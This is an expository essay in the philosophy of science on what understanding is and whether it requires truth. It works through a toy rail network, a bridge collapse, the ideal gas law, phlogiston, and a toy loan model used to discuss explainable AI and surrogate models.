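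Rosa's method becomes impractical as the network grows, because she has to learn a route for each pair of stations. A ring of n stations has n links but n(n−1)/2 pairs.

| Stations | Links on the map | Routes in the list | Station names in the list | Routes lost when one link closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 15 | 42 | 3 to 6 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,190 | 45 to 55 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 129,950 | 1,225 to 1,275 |

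The number of lost routes varies because two equally short routes connect opposite stations, and Rosa may have learned either. With 100 stations, a single closure makes about a quarter of the routes on her list unusable, while Mark still has to remove only one link.

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld proposed a new account based on this kind of saving in *Understanding as Compression* (2019). On this account, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. She needs a compact core of information, a mental process for unpacking it, and some idea of which results are relevant.

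Wilkenfeld takes his main example from teaching logic. Just after cramming for an exam, his students may be able to recite more facts about logic than he can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps. He has not memorised the derivation, since he can rebuild it from a few rules and strategies. A fellow graduate student of his memorised an entire proof about a logical system so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten even a fairly trivial step, he would have been lost.

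To make compression more precise, Wilkenfeld borrows the principle of minimum description length from statistics. It measures a description of some data by adding two lengths:

total length = L(H) + L(D given H)

L(H) is the length of a general hypothesis about the data, and L(D given H) is the length of whatever one must add to the hypothesis to specify the data. Mark's hypothesis is that the stations form a ring and that the best route is the shorter way round. He only has to add the order of the stations. If a new line crossed the ring from A to D, he would add it as an exception, which would make the total a little longer.

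Short descriptions can also predict new data better. Measurements usually contain random errors, and a complicated curve that passes through every point will reproduce these errors in its predictions. Wilkenfeld gives an example with 22 data points that roughly follow a quadratic, a curve with one bend. Someone who remembers the quadratic and expects some error will predict new points better than someone who remembers a tenth-degree curve that fits the old points more closely. He admits that his account has an awkward consequence if we want to understand only these 22 points. The complicated curve may be a shorter way to record them than the quadratic plus 22 separate errors, so it would give more understanding.

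Wilkenfeld's account concerns compression that people could use to reconstruct information. This is Wilkenfeld's reply to the objection that a computer can shrink Rosa's list by replacing common strings of letters with symbols, without helping anyone understand the railway better. The reply is incomplete, because someone with an unusual memory might learn to unpack the code in her head. But Wilkenfeld can still say that Mark understands the network better than she does, because she would recover only the 15 routes, while Mark can generate both those routes and the detours from his map.

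On Wilkenfeld's account, someone can memorise facts about a subject and still understand it. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, but he can also work out any product by repeated addition. Similarly, Rosa could keep her list for everyday use and still understand the network if she also learned the map.

### Do the two accounts ever disagree?

Wilkenfeld's 2013 definition gives the conditions for understanding something, whereas the 2019 one is used to compare how well two people understand it. The same person usually does better on both, because a compact representation is often easy to modify. But Wilkenfeld argues that someone can do well on either account and poorly on the other.

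A person may be able to modify a representation without having compressed anything. Wilkenfeld imagines someone who has memorised a method for repairing mistakes in a proof, but the method is even more complicated than the proof. Similarly, Rosa could cope with any single closure by learning a separate list of 15 routes for each link that might close, which would add 90 routes to her original 15. Wilkenfeld does not see how his 2013 account could deny that such a person understands. On the 2019 account, Rosa would still be far behind Mark, who gets the same answers from six links.

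A defender of the earlier account could test Rosa with two links closed at once, a case for which she has no list. But she could memorise those lists too. Six links can be open or closed in 64 combinations, so 960 entries would cover every possible journey. With 100 links there are about 10³⁰ combinations, far more than anyone could memorise. The accounts therefore disagree about Rosa only when the network is small enough for her to memorise the lists for every combination.

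Wilkenfeld's other case is a logician who has compressed a proof and would never make a mistake in it, but could not adapt it to a different logic. The 2013 account implies that he does not understand the proof, which Wilkenfeld now thinks is the wrong result. The rail map makes it less obvious that this result is wrong. Suppose Mark could work out all 15 routes from the six links but had no idea what to do if one closed. Most people would probably say that he understood the network less well than before. The 2019 account can agree if detours count as useful information about the network, because Mark could no longer generate them. But then the ability to consider changes is part of what makes his compressed representation valuable, as it was in the 2013 account.

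### Useful stories and useful mistakes

Kelp objects that too many representations qualify as understanding under Wilkenfeld's 2013 definition. He imagines a woman who invents a story in which the Indian elephant descends from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. Her story is very detailed, and she can correct small errors in it and draw many conclusions from it. Kelp denies that it has improved her understanding of how elephants evolved, even if it is true by sheer coincidence. He adds that if she were a biology professor, it would be unacceptable for her to teach the story in a lecture.

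If the story is false, Wilkenfeld can reply that most inferences she draws about real elephants will fail. If it is true by coincidence, he can appeal to the condition about alternative situations, because she would have told the same story and been wrong if elephants had evolved slightly differently. Kelp's point about the lecture is weaker, because we would object to a professor who taught something without evidence whether or not it helped anyone understand.

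Wilkenfeld himself found a more difficult case. Ptolemaic astronomers believed that the sun and planets circle the Earth, and Copernicus's sun-centred system at first made less accurate predictions than theirs. Their success was no accident, since adjusting the equations of an Earth-centred system can make them equivalent to those of a sun-centred one. An astronomer with such a system has a useful representation that she can manipulate, so the 2013 definition implies that she understands the planets. Wilkenfeld does not insist that this is wrong, but he thinks that, other things being equal, someone who puts the sun at the centre understands them better.

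### Accuracy and ability as separate dimensions

In *MUDdy understanding* (MUD stands for "Multiple Understanding Dimensions"), Wilkenfeld therefore proposes that we assess understanding on at least two dimensions. One is how accurately a person represents the world. Another is intelligibility, which he defines more broadly than de Regt and Dieks as whatever the person's understanding enables her to do or infer. How much we care about each depends on context. If we are hiring someone to build a bridge, we care most about what she can do, but in a textbook of theoretical physics we care more about accuracy. The Ptolemaic astronomer could score higher than Copernicus on intelligibility and lower on accuracy.

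To show that accuracy matters in its own right, Wilkenfeld imagines a world in which diviners always correctly predict where Venus will appear by examining the livers of dead animals. They have detailed laws and professional conventions, but their predictions come true by chance. Wilkenfeld thinks they have very little understanding, however useful their predictions are. De Regt and Gijsbers reply that the diviners' advice would be useless for manipulating the world unless it had some causal connection with what happens. Wilkenfeld answers that successful manipulation could also happen by chance. He accepts that some readers may prefer to rely on the Ptolemaic case, since the diviner example requires an endless run of coincidences.

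Wilkenfeld's best argument that ability matters separately comes from earlier work with Jennifer Hellmann on simulated termites. Each termite walks at random until it meets a wood chip, then picks the chip up if it is carrying nothing or drops its own chip if it is carrying one. Many termites following these rules will clear a landscape of scattered chips. A person can know the rules and the result but not see how one leads to the other until she runs a simulation. The rules are also a highly compressed description of the termites' behaviour, but they are of little use to someone who cannot work out the behaviour from them. This supports Wilkenfeld's claim that a researcher who can use the model understands the termites better than one who has only read about it. Khalifa could reply that the simulation merely gives the researcher more information about the steps between the rules and the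 result.

### Søndergaard's case for usability alone

Søndergaard thinks that one dimension is enough. He holds that the quality of a person's understanding depends only on usability, which has three components:

- *Manageability* is how easily she can work with her representation.
- *Reliability* is how often she succeeds at a type of task, including in situations that could have arisen but did not.
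- *Scope* is how many types of tasks she can do.

In his view, accuracy is valuable because it usually makes people more reliable at a wider range of tasks. A driver who thinks her car has run out of petrol when the battery is flat will fill the tank and still be unable to start it. Too much accuracy can also make a representation harder to manage. Since usability explains why accuracy matters, Søndergaard argues that it is simpler not to treat accuracy as a separate value.

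Suppose another traveller, Nina, thinks there is a seventh station between C and D. She can give correct directions and work out detours, but if she counts stops on the way from C to E, she will stay on the train too long. If someone corrects her, her map becomes both more accurate and more useful, so both philosophers can explain why she now understands the network better. To decide between them, we need a case in which a map improves in only one of these ways.

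Wilkenfeld says that a clear case in which one dimension improved without any gain in understanding would challenge his view, and that he knows of no such case. Søndergaard's discussion of useless truths seems to provide one. A father who knows that his daughter is four could add the true belief that her age to the seventh power is 16,384, but this would not help him understand her. Wilkenfeld could answer that the belief hardly makes the father's picture of her more accurate either, since it follows from something he already knew. This is reasonable, but it means that having more true beliefs is not enough for greater accuracy.

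Copernicus is a harder case for Søndergaard, who first responds that the new system temporarily set back understanding because it raised many questions its supporters could not yet answer. If readers disagree, he suggests that a more accurate theory may improve understanding because it is likely to become more useful later, or because accuracy is useful in general. But either reply would allow Copernicus to understand the planets better when he could do less with his theory. That is very close to Wilkenfeld's position, and it makes Søndergaard's view harder to test, because almost any accurate theory might become useful one day.

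### Kelp's alternative to ability and explanation

Other philosophers doubt that ability is part of understanding. Wesley Van Camp argues that abilities demonstrate an underlying state. Søndergaard agrees that understanding is not simply an ability, and thinks this state is some kind of representation. Wilkenfeld's 2013 account includes a representation, but also requires the thinker to be able to use it. Someone who treated ability only as a sign of understanding would say that Mark understands the network because of the map in his head, and that his detours just show he has it. But Rosa's list contains the same links, so it is hard to explain why Mark's representation is better without mentioning what he can do with it.

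Kelp thinks that the difference lies in how a person's knowledge fits together. He presents his account in three steps:

1. A person understands something as well as possible if she knows everything about it and her knowledge is as well-connected as it can be.
2. The closer she gets to this ideal, the better she understands.
3. In a given context, she counts as understanding if she is close enough to the ideal that she would succeed at the relevant tasks if she had the necessary skills.

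To illustrate what he means by "well-connected", Kelp imagines someone who learns that a liquid turned a piece of blue litmus paper red, that only acids do this, and that the liquid is an acid. If this person hears each fact from a different person in a different language and never puts them together, he understands little. His knowledge becomes better connected when he bases his belief that the liquid is an acid on the other two facts.

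Kelp maintains that his omniscient being, whose knowledge is complete and well-connected, would understand everything even if it were unable, and not just unwilling, to draw inferences. Wilkenfeld answers that even if that is right, the being might understand better if it could also use what it knows. Søndergaard points out that human minds are limited. An omniscient being could store the best routes for all 10³⁰ combinations of open and closed links, but a person has to work out the ones she needs. This reply is persuasive about human understanding, though it leaves open the possibility that some minds could understand without this ability.

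Kelp argues against explanation accounts with the example of a student who learns the correct explanation of how bodies fall. She then hears Aristotle's rival explanation, which seems equally plausible, and cannot choose between them until she learns Galileo's argument. Kelp thinks the student now understands falling bodies better than she did at first, although she has the same explanation. This is a problem for Khalifa's 2013 view that explanations set the standard for ideal understanding. Khalifa's later account handles the case better, because he says that people also improve their understanding by making their grasp of explanations more like scientific knowledge, and scientists compare rival explanations.

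Kelp's account explains why Mark does better than Rosa, since she does not base her beliefs about long routes on her beliefs about short ones. But his third step seems to commit him to saying that Rosa understands the network after all, because if she had the skill of joining routes together, she could find the detour using only what she already knows. He could reply that the ability to join routes is part of well-connected knowledge, not a further skill. He would then need to explain where knowledge ends and skill begins, which is much the same question that divides him from Wilkenfeld.

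It is also unclear how to measure distance from complete, well-connected knowledge. Suppose Rosa learns every fare, timetable and station manager's name, while Mark still knows only the six links. Rosa knows more, but Mark's knowledge is better connected. Kelp suggests that completeness may correspond to the breadth of understanding and connectedness to its depth, but he does not say how to weigh them against each other. He points out that his rivals have no precise measure of degrees of understanding either.

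### Five conditions for ideal understanding

Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, think Kelp is right to start from an ideal but that his version is too general to say much about scientific practice. They also want knowledge of a phenomenon to fit with a person's other beliefs, including her beliefs about different theories and about what the world is made of. They start from Wilkenfeld's two dimensions and add three more. On their account, a person ideally understands a phenomenon by means of a theory only if

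- the theory represents the phenomenon accurately enough;
- the theory is intelligible to her;
- she can extract enough truths from it;
- she has reasonable grounds for endorsing it;
- it fits with the rest of her beliefs.

The condition about extracting truths is useful because people often work with representations that are partly wrong. A typical rail map might show the six stations evenly spaced on a perfect circle. A tourist who takes this literally will form false beliefs about distances, whereas a local will use the map only for the order of the stations. The local therefore gets more truth and less error from the same map. The condition about fit separates understanding from skill. An expert astrologer may be very good at using astrology while thinking it is fantasy, and Hubert and Malfatti deny that she ideally understands anything by means of it.

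Hubert and Malfatti argue that these conditions are necessary and leave open whether there are others. This caution is sensible, because two locals could meet all five conditions, yet one could understand the network better by also knowing the real distances between stations. Each condition also comes in degrees, and they leave the detailed study of degrees of understanding for later work. Someone with good grounds for trusting a map she can hardly read may therefore be closer to the ideal, or further from it, than someone who skilfully uses a map he found in the street.

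## An engineer who explains a bridge collapse with a false theory

Hubert and Malfatti require a theory to be accurate enough and to yield enough truths, but they do not say how much falsehood is compatible with understanding. Pritchard's householder, who blames vandals for a fire that started in faulty wiring, does not understand why his house burned down. Páez contrasts him with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Her theory is strictly false, since physicists have replaced it with relativity and quantum mechanics, but it would be odd to say that she cannot understand why the bridge fell. Páez also describes an economist who explains a sudden rise in inflation with a macroeconomic model that cannot be literally true. He concludes that understanding-why is factive only in simple cases, where someone can give a complete analysis of the relevant causes.

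The householder is wrong about the cause of the fire, whereas the engineer may be right about the cause of the collapse, such as a lorry hitting a pier, and wrong only about the exact laws that connect the two events. Doyle, Egan and colleagues observe in *Non-Factive Understanding* that it borders on incoherence to say that a house burned down because of faulty wiring but the wiring wasn't faulty. But one can coherently say that a bridge fell because a lorry hit a pier and that Newton's laws are not exactly true.

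The two errors also affect answers to what-if questions differently. The householder wrongly thinks that better locks would have saved his house and that new wiring would have made no difference. The engineer can correctly say what would have happened if the lorry had been lighter or slower.

### How much has to be true?

On the strictest view, everything that makes up a person's understanding has to be true. Ross, in *The truth about better understanding?*, defends a strictly factive theory against Elgin. Someone who takes this view can still accept that experts with a few false beliefs understand their field, by saying that only their true beliefs make up their understanding and that the false ones are at best useful for reaching it.

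Moderate factivists require only the central claims to be true. Páez lists Kvanvig, Moti Mizrahi, and Adam Carter and Emma Gordon among them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moderate factivists still have to explain what makes a belief central, and why a single false central belief should prevent someone from understanding a large subject if she is right about everything else. Newton's laws are also central to the engineer's explanation, so the moderate view does not by itself show how she can understand the collapse.

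Elgin (2007) rejects both views in *Understanding and The Facts*. In one example, a second-grader believes that humans descended from apes. The common ancestor of humans and the other great apes was not strictly an ape, so the child's central belief is false. But she understands evolution better than someone who thinks that humans did not evolve. Similarly, Copernicus improved our understanding of the planets although he thought the Earth's orbit was a circle, and Kepler improved it again by replacing the circle with an ellipse.

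Elgin also thinks that science will always need idealisations, assumptions that scientists know to be false. She calls them "felicitous falsehoods". In a passage that Páez quotes, she says a model can be "true enough" because it is approximately true, because it is wrong only in irrelevant respects, or because it fails only in cases that nobody cares about. A model may be true enough for one purpose but not for another.

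De Regt argues in his 2015 paper that understanding does not require truth. If it did, we might have to conclude that in many or even all cases scientists do not understand what they study, because they often rely on highly unrealistic or even fictional models. He prefers to drop the requirement because he identifies understanding with a predictive skill, which needs an intelligible theory but not necessarily a true one.

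The householder is a problem for de Regt. Suppose he finds a broken window and an empty petrol can, both there by coincidence. The story about vandals is easy to reason with and fits everything he has seen, but he still does not understand why the house burned down. De Regt could answer that the story will lead the householder to false predictions. If the householder rebuilds with stronger locks and the same wiring, he will wrongly expect the house to be safe. This is a good answer, but it works only because the story is wrong about what the fire depended on.

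### A lorry at 30 metres per second

To see how much the falsehood of Newtonian physics matters, suppose that a 20-tonne lorry hit one of the bridge's piers at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h, and that its front crumpled by 2 metres as it stopped. If it slowed at a steady rate, the force on the pier was

F = mv²/(2d) = (20,000 × 30²)/(2 × 2) = 4.5 million newtons,

where m is the lorry's mass, v its speed and d the distance by which it crumpled. The pier could withstand only 3 million newtons, so it broke and the deck fell. The engineer can add that at 20 m/s the force would have been 2 million newtons and the pier would have stood.

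According to relativity, the lorry's momentum is larger than Newton's formula gives by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At low speeds this factor is very close to 1 + v²/(2c²), so at 30 m/s the correction is about 5 parts in 10¹⁵. The correction to the force is proportionally similar and comes to less than a ten-millionth of a newton. The lorry would have to travel at about 42,000 kilometres per second for the correction to its momentum to reach 1 per cent.

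A defender of truth can therefore say that the engineer relies on the true claim that Newton's laws are accurate to within about one part in 10¹⁴ at road speeds. The same reply applies to a Victorian engineer who believed the laws were exactly true. His belief was false, but it implied that the force was between 4.4 and 4.6 million newtons, and if that was true, the explanation needed nothing more precise.

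Pritchard instead suggests that people can use a theory without believing it. A modern engineer knows that Newton's laws are not exact, so she need not believe anything false about them. This reply is plausible for her but does not help with the Victorian.

The reply about approximate behaviour covers the theory's numbers but not everything the theory describes. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, lists "gravitational force" beside "phlogiston" among the terms of past theories that appear to refer to nothing real. In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of space and time, not a force. If the engineer says that a gravitational force pulled the deck down, she seems to cite a cause that does not exist. She could say instead that objects near the ground accelerate downwards at about 9.8 m/s² when nothing holds them up, which is true on either theory. That claim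 explains why the deck fell when the pier broke, but not why unsupported things fall.

Ignoring relativity is also the smallest error in her calculation. A larger one is her assumption that the lorry slowed at a steady rate. If the force rose steadily from zero as the front crumpled, its peak would be twice the average, or 9 million newtons. The pier would still have broken at 30 m/s, so her explanation of the collapse survives this error. But at 20 m/s, with the same crumpling distance, the peak would be 4 million newtons, which would also have broken the pier, so her answer about the slower lorry would be wrong. The people rebuilding the bridge would want to know about slower lorries, and she would mislead them because of an ordinary simplification, not because her theory is false.

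### Molecules that do not interact

Páez's economist cannot appeal so easily to approximate truth. Many macroeconomic models treat millions of households as one typical household, which is not a close approximation to any real economy. Philosophers usually discuss such idealisations using a simpler example, the ideal gas law:

PV = NkT

P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules and T the temperature in kelvin. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy.

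Doyle and colleagues argue that philosophers have often looked for the falsehood in the wrong place. The false assumption, that the molecules do not interact, is in the derivation of the ideal gas law. The law itself does not mention forces between molecules. The derivation starts from the partition function, Z, which adds up all the states the gas could be in, weighted by their relative probabilities.

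1. If the molecules do not interact, each can be anywhere in the container regardless of the others, so the number of states open to it is proportional to V.
2. Multiplying the contributions of all N molecules makes Z proportional to Vᴺ.
3. The logarithm of Z is therefore N ln V plus terms that do not depend on the volume. It changes with volume at the rate N/V.
4. The pressure is kT times this rate, so P = NkT/V.

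If the molecules do interact, the first step fails, because what each one does depends on where all the others are.

Doyle and colleagues argue that non-factivism requires a claim that meets three conditions. The claim must be false, it must provide understanding of something, and dropping it or replacing it with a more accurate claim must not improve that understanding. They think the assumption that gas molecules do not interact meets all three. They deny that it is even approximately true. "It is three o'clock" is approximately true at 3:01, but far more than a few of the molecules in a gas interact. A gas whose molecules never interacted could not settle into the equilibrium that gives it a definite temperature and pressure.

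A defender of truth can reply that the relevant truth is about the *effects* of the interactions. In a thin gas, they make hardly any difference to the pressure. The van der Waals equation shows how small the difference is:

(P + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = NkT

Here a represents the attraction between molecules, and b represents the space they take up. The table compares the two equations for one mole (44 grams) of carbon dioxide at 300 K.

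| Volume | Pressure from the ideal gas law | Pressure from the van der Waals equation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | Ideal figure 0.4% higher |
| 2.5 litres | 9.98 bar | 9.57 bar | Ideal figure 4% higher |
| 0.25 litres | 99.8 bar | 62.1 bar | Ideal figure 61% higher |

The van der Waals equation is also an approximation, but it is accurate enough to show where the reply works. Someone who ignores the interactions can truly say that they hardly matter at 25 litres, but not at 0.25 litres. If she uses the ideal gas law at the smaller volume to decide how much gas a cylinder will hold, she will be badly wrong.

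Scientists can also derive the ideal gas law from a more exact equation, the virial expansion:

PV/(NkT) = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

B represents interactions between pairs of molecules, C those among three, and so on. In a thin gas these terms almost vanish, which explains why the false assumption works. Doyle and colleagues respond that this derivation requires harder calculations and its own idealisation, since it treats the volume and the number of molecules as infinite. They think the simpler derivation is better for showing *that* the interactions are irrelevant, though the virial one shows more clearly *why*.

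This comparison is fair if each person knows only one derivation. But a person who knows both can also say when the ideal gas law will fail, so she seems to understand gases better than someone who knows only the simpler derivation. According to a footnote in the published version of *Non-factive Understanding*, some of its authors reject the argument, though they all consider it the best case for non-factivism that can be made from the ideal gas law.

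Liquid helium is a harder test, because interactions among its atoms make a large difference. Physicists can nevertheless model it as a gas whose atoms do not interact. In this model, ordinary helium undergoes a transition at 3.3 K in which many atoms settle into the same quantum state. Real helium undergoes such a transition at 2.17 K and becomes a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction. The model is therefore right that the transition happens if helium is cooled far enough, but wrong about helium at 3 K. It does worse with helium-3, a rare, lighter form whose atoms cannot share a quantum state in this way. In the model, helium-3 never becomes a superfluid, but real helium-3 does so within a few thousandths of a degree of absolute zero, because its atoms interact and form pairs.

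### Using a falsehood without including it

Jones argues in *Don't Blame the Idealizations* that idealising conditions limit what a hypothesis claims. The ideal gas law is exactly true of a gas whose molecules are point-like and do not interact, so the idealisations do not make it false. But anyone who wants to understand the carbon dioxide in a real cylinder still needs to know how closely it behaves like such a gas.

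Other philosophers accept that the models are false but hold that scientists use them to obtain true information, and that only this information is part of the scientists' understanding. Spagnesi, in *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, calls this view the Derivation Thesis and finds versions of it in Alisa Bokulich, Insa Lawler, Collin Rice and Christopher Pincock. For instance, the model of helium can lead a physicist to the truth that ordinary helium becomes a superfluid because its atoms can share a quantum state.

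Spagnesi thinks the thesis needs an extra condition, because an unreliable astrological model might give true explanations by luck, much like the history book whose author invented everything and happened to be right. The condition is that scientists use the model as a standard and systematically compare real phenomena with it. A chemist can do this with the table above. As she compresses the carbon dioxide, its pressure is further and further below the ideal figure, from which she can infer that the molecules attract one another. The astrologer can't learn anything comparable from his lucky successes.

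The Derivation Thesis is a good reply to Elgin's claim that science needs falsehoods, since people can need a tool to make something without the tool becoming part of it. Elgin and her opponents can both accept that the physicist used a false model, could not easily have managed without it and learned something true. They may disagree about little beyond whether to count the model as part of the physicist's understanding or as the means by which she reached it.

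### Phlogiston

Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. With this theory, they could correctly answer several what-if questions. They could say that a candle covered by a jar would go out because the air inside could absorb only so much phlogiston, and that it would burn longer in a larger jar. When Joseph Priestley found that candles burned unusually well in the gas we now call oxygen, he took it to be air without phlogiston, which could therefore absorb more of it.

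The theory did badly on questions about weight. If tin loses phlogiston when heated in air, what remains should weigh less. But 10 grams of tin turn into about 12.7 grams of tin oxide. Kitcher thinks new evidence in the 1780s defeated the theory. But according to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (Chang, 2010), he grants that at first it was not clearly less successful than Antoine Lavoisier's rival theory.

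Phlogiston is not even approximately real, but chemists who believed in it were right that the burning of a candle and the conversion of a metal into its oxide are the same kind of process, and that a closed supply of air can support only so much burning. They thought that the substance gave something off to the air in these processes, whereas modern chemists say that it takes something up. Many of their answers were therefore still right, but those that depend on the direction of the exchange, such as answers about weight, were wrong.

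Kvanvig would have to deny that these chemists understood combustion, since their central belief was false. He could allow them what Grimm calls subjective understanding, a grasp of how claims fit together whether or not the claims are true. De Regt can credit them with real understanding to the extent that they could use the theory to make predictions. A supporter of the Derivation Thesis can accept that they understood a little, namely the truths they had reached through the theory. This last description seems best, because it explains why they understood more than someone with no theory of burning and less than Lavoisier.

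### Which errors are harmless?

Suppose the engineer writes a one-page account of the collapse for the local council, which wants to know how to protect the new bridge. The table shows four errors the account might contain.

| Error | Questions the council could still answer | Questions it would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's laws are treated as exact | What would a lorry do at any road speed? | None about traffic |
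| The force is treated as steady | Would a heavier lorry at 30 m/s have broken the pier? | Would a 20 m/s speed limit have saved it? |
| The wind is left out | What would happen on a calm day? | What would happen in a gale? |
| Rust is blamed instead of the lorry | Few that matter | Would a barrier in front of the pier have helped? |

A strict factivist would let the council use the account but would count only its true content as understanding. She could make more of the account true by qualifying it, for instance by calling 4.5 million newtons the *average* force. A moderate factivist would reject the error about rust and might accept the other errors as peripheral. But the assumption of a steady force, though peripheral to why the pier broke at 30 m/s, is central to whether it would have broken at 20 m/s. Moderate factivists therefore have to specify the questions before they can say which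 claims are central.

Elgin would accept any of the first three errors if the account were true enough for the council's purposes, without requiring the engineer to restate it as a set of truths. De Regt would ask whether the council could use the account to predict what will happen. He could in principle accept a false account of the cause, but the rust account would fail his test if another lorry hit a newly painted pier.

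The council also needs to know where the account stops working. Páez makes the same demand of surrogate models, which he compares to scientific idealisations. If the engineer says that her formula gives only the average force, the council can still use the formula to understand the collapse but will know not to rely on it when choosing a speed limit.

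## Understanding a loan decision made by an opaque model

Suppose a bank uses an opaque model to decide who gets a loan, and refuses Ana. She may want to know why and what she could change before she applies again. Developers try to answer such questions with *post-hoc* methods, which leave the model as it is and describe its behaviour afterwards. Local methods describe the model's behaviour for one applicant and others very like her, while global methods describe its behaviour for applicants in general. Researchers call this field explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

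Páez argues that understanding a single decision requires some understanding of the model that made it. The argument is easier to assess with a toy model whose formula we can see.

### A toy loan model

The model uses three figures, all in thousands:

score = max(0, income − 2 × debt) + max(0, savings − 30)

Here max(0, x) means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The model approves a loan if the score is at least 20. Ana has an income of 50, a debt of 20 and savings of 10. The first part of her score is 50 − 40 = 10. The second part is 0, because her savings are below 30. Her total score is 10, so the model rejects her application.

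The bank's staff cannot see the formula, but they can enter different figures and look at the result.

| Change to Ana's figures | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Refused |
| Savings up by 10 | 10 | Refused |
| Income up by 10 | 20 | Approved |
| Debt down by 5 | 20 | Approved |
| Savings up by 30 | 20 | Approved |
| Income up by 5 and savings up by 25 | 20 | Approved |

Real models are built from similar parts. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes a deep neural network as layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a signal if the sum is high enough. The toy model has two such units, whereas some real networks have hundreds of billions of connections between units.

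### From what-if questions to the whole model

Páez's argument has four steps:

1. A person who understands why the model refused Ana can answer what-if questions about the refusal, such as whether more savings would have helped.
2. People who only change the inputs and watch the outputs can form generalisations, but these have a "very weak inductive base".
3. Real counterfactual reasoning is "purely theoretical, based on knowledge about how the model works".
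4. Understanding a decision therefore requires some objectual understanding of the model.

He reaches the same conclusion about the model as about the atmosphere, that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a local scale.

Ana's case shows why he distrusts tinkering. An employee adds 10 to her savings, then another 10, and the decision stays the same each time. The employee may well tell her that savings are irrelevant, although savings of 40 would have won her the loan. Someone who knows the formula would not make this mistake, and could also tell Ana that an extra 5 of income and an extra 25 of savings would be enough together, though neither would be enough alone.

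The employee could have tried larger changes, and a computer could try every combination. If each of the three figures can be any whole number from 0 to 99, there are a million combinations, which a computer can easily test. With 20 such inputs there would be 10⁴⁰, far too many to try. How well tinkering works therefore depends on how many inputs there are and how widely someone searches.

Theory seems to differ from tinkering in kind, and not only in reach, because it supplies the rule that generates the results rather than a list of them. Suppose the bank stored all one million of the toy model's decisions. The employee could answer any question about a change in an applicant's figures by looking it up, much as Rosa could recite every route on the railway. But he could not tell from the list what would happen if the bank counted savings from 20 instead of 30. Someone who knows the formula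 can work out that Ana would then need savings of only 30.

However, the employee might study the scores, notice the pattern and write down the formula. He would then have the theoretical knowledge that Páez asks for, and he would have reached it entirely by tinkering. Climate scientists also base their theories on observation. It is therefore an exaggeration to call counterfactual reasoning "purely" theoretical, as the third step does. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), Páez accepts part of this reply. He says in a footnote that developers can treat the results of many trials as cumulative evidence for a hypothesis about which features matter most. He adds that a global explanation is a more systematic way to find these features and the relationships between them. This claim about how much each method can reveal is more plausible than the claim in the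 third step.

### The case for surrogate models

Páez wants people to gain this wider understanding from surrogate models. Given an opaque model f, developers train a simpler model M to give nearly the same output as f for each input x, or M(x) ≈ f(x). M is usually a linear equation, a list of if-then rules, or a decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to a decision. Users who can follow M can see how its inputs combine and work out what it would do in a new case.

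In his 2019 paper, Páez says that a good surrogate has to match the opaque model closely, come with a clear account of its limits and be easy for its intended users to follow. These aims conflict, since a closer match usually needs a more complicated surrogate. He adds that there was little evidence about which kinds of surrogate people find easiest. In a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, people working on credit-scoring problems were more accurate, faster and more confident with a type of decision table than with trees or rules. But the participants were 51 graduate business students, and the tables and trees were very simple.

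Developers usually build a surrogate from the opaque model's outputs, so it rests on the same sort of evidence as the employee's guess about savings. Its advantages are that it normally draws on far more trials and organises the results into a rule, but it does not show users the inside of the model. According to the 2024 paper, simple surrogates contain no information about the steps the opaque model takes to compute its answer.

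### Functional and mechanistic understanding

Páez rejects what he calls a purely functional understanding of opaque models. He takes the term from psychology, where Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding* contrasts two ways of understanding why an alarm clock beeps. A person with mechanistic understanding knows that the beeping starts when a circuit connects the buzzer to a power source. A person with functional understanding knows that the clock beeps to wake its owner. She can predict that it will ring at seven without knowing anything about circuits, as long as it works as designed.

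These two ways of thinking lead people to different conclusions. In an experiment by Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne, participants read about a plant called a narp. A gene causes its speckled pattern, which attracts butterflies that help pollinate it. Participants who explained the pattern by its function were more likely than others to expect another plant that attracts butterflies to share further features of the narp's pattern. Páez infers that functional understanding of a model makes it easy for users to conclude that similar inputs will produce similar decisions.

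But Páez uses "functional" more broadly than Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld do. For them it concerns purposes and goals, while Páez also includes knowing which inputs go with which outputs. In Ana's case, these two kinds of knowledge lead to different expectations. Someone who knows that the bank wants borrowers who will repay would expect savings of 20 to help her more than savings of 10, but watching the model's outputs would show that the extra 10 makes no difference.

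Páez also goes further than his source, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, when he calls functional understanding a different kind of understanding "altogether". He cites its different content, uses and feel. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld discuss the same three differences and conclude that they are not enough to establish a different kind, because in their view they show that people understand different *things* about the clock. They offer other arguments for a difference in kind, which they call tentative. One is that only a functional understanding lets people judge how well the clock does its job.

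Páez's practical objections are stronger. He says that settling for functional understanding means trusting the model like an oracle. The first problem is that patterns in past data may not continue. Suppose that few of the bank's past customers had savings above 30, and that it now starts lending to retired people. An applicant with no income, a debt of 40 and savings of 60 scores 30, so the model approves him. His debt does not count against him, because the first part of the score cannot fall below 0. The bank could not foresee this from the model's good record with earlier customers, but anyone who knew the formula could.

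Developers may also oversimplify functional explanations by tailoring them to what users expect. Páez worries about responsibility too, because a court cannot decide who was at fault for a harmful decision from the model's past accuracy alone. He accepts that none of this matters much when the model only recommends films or books.

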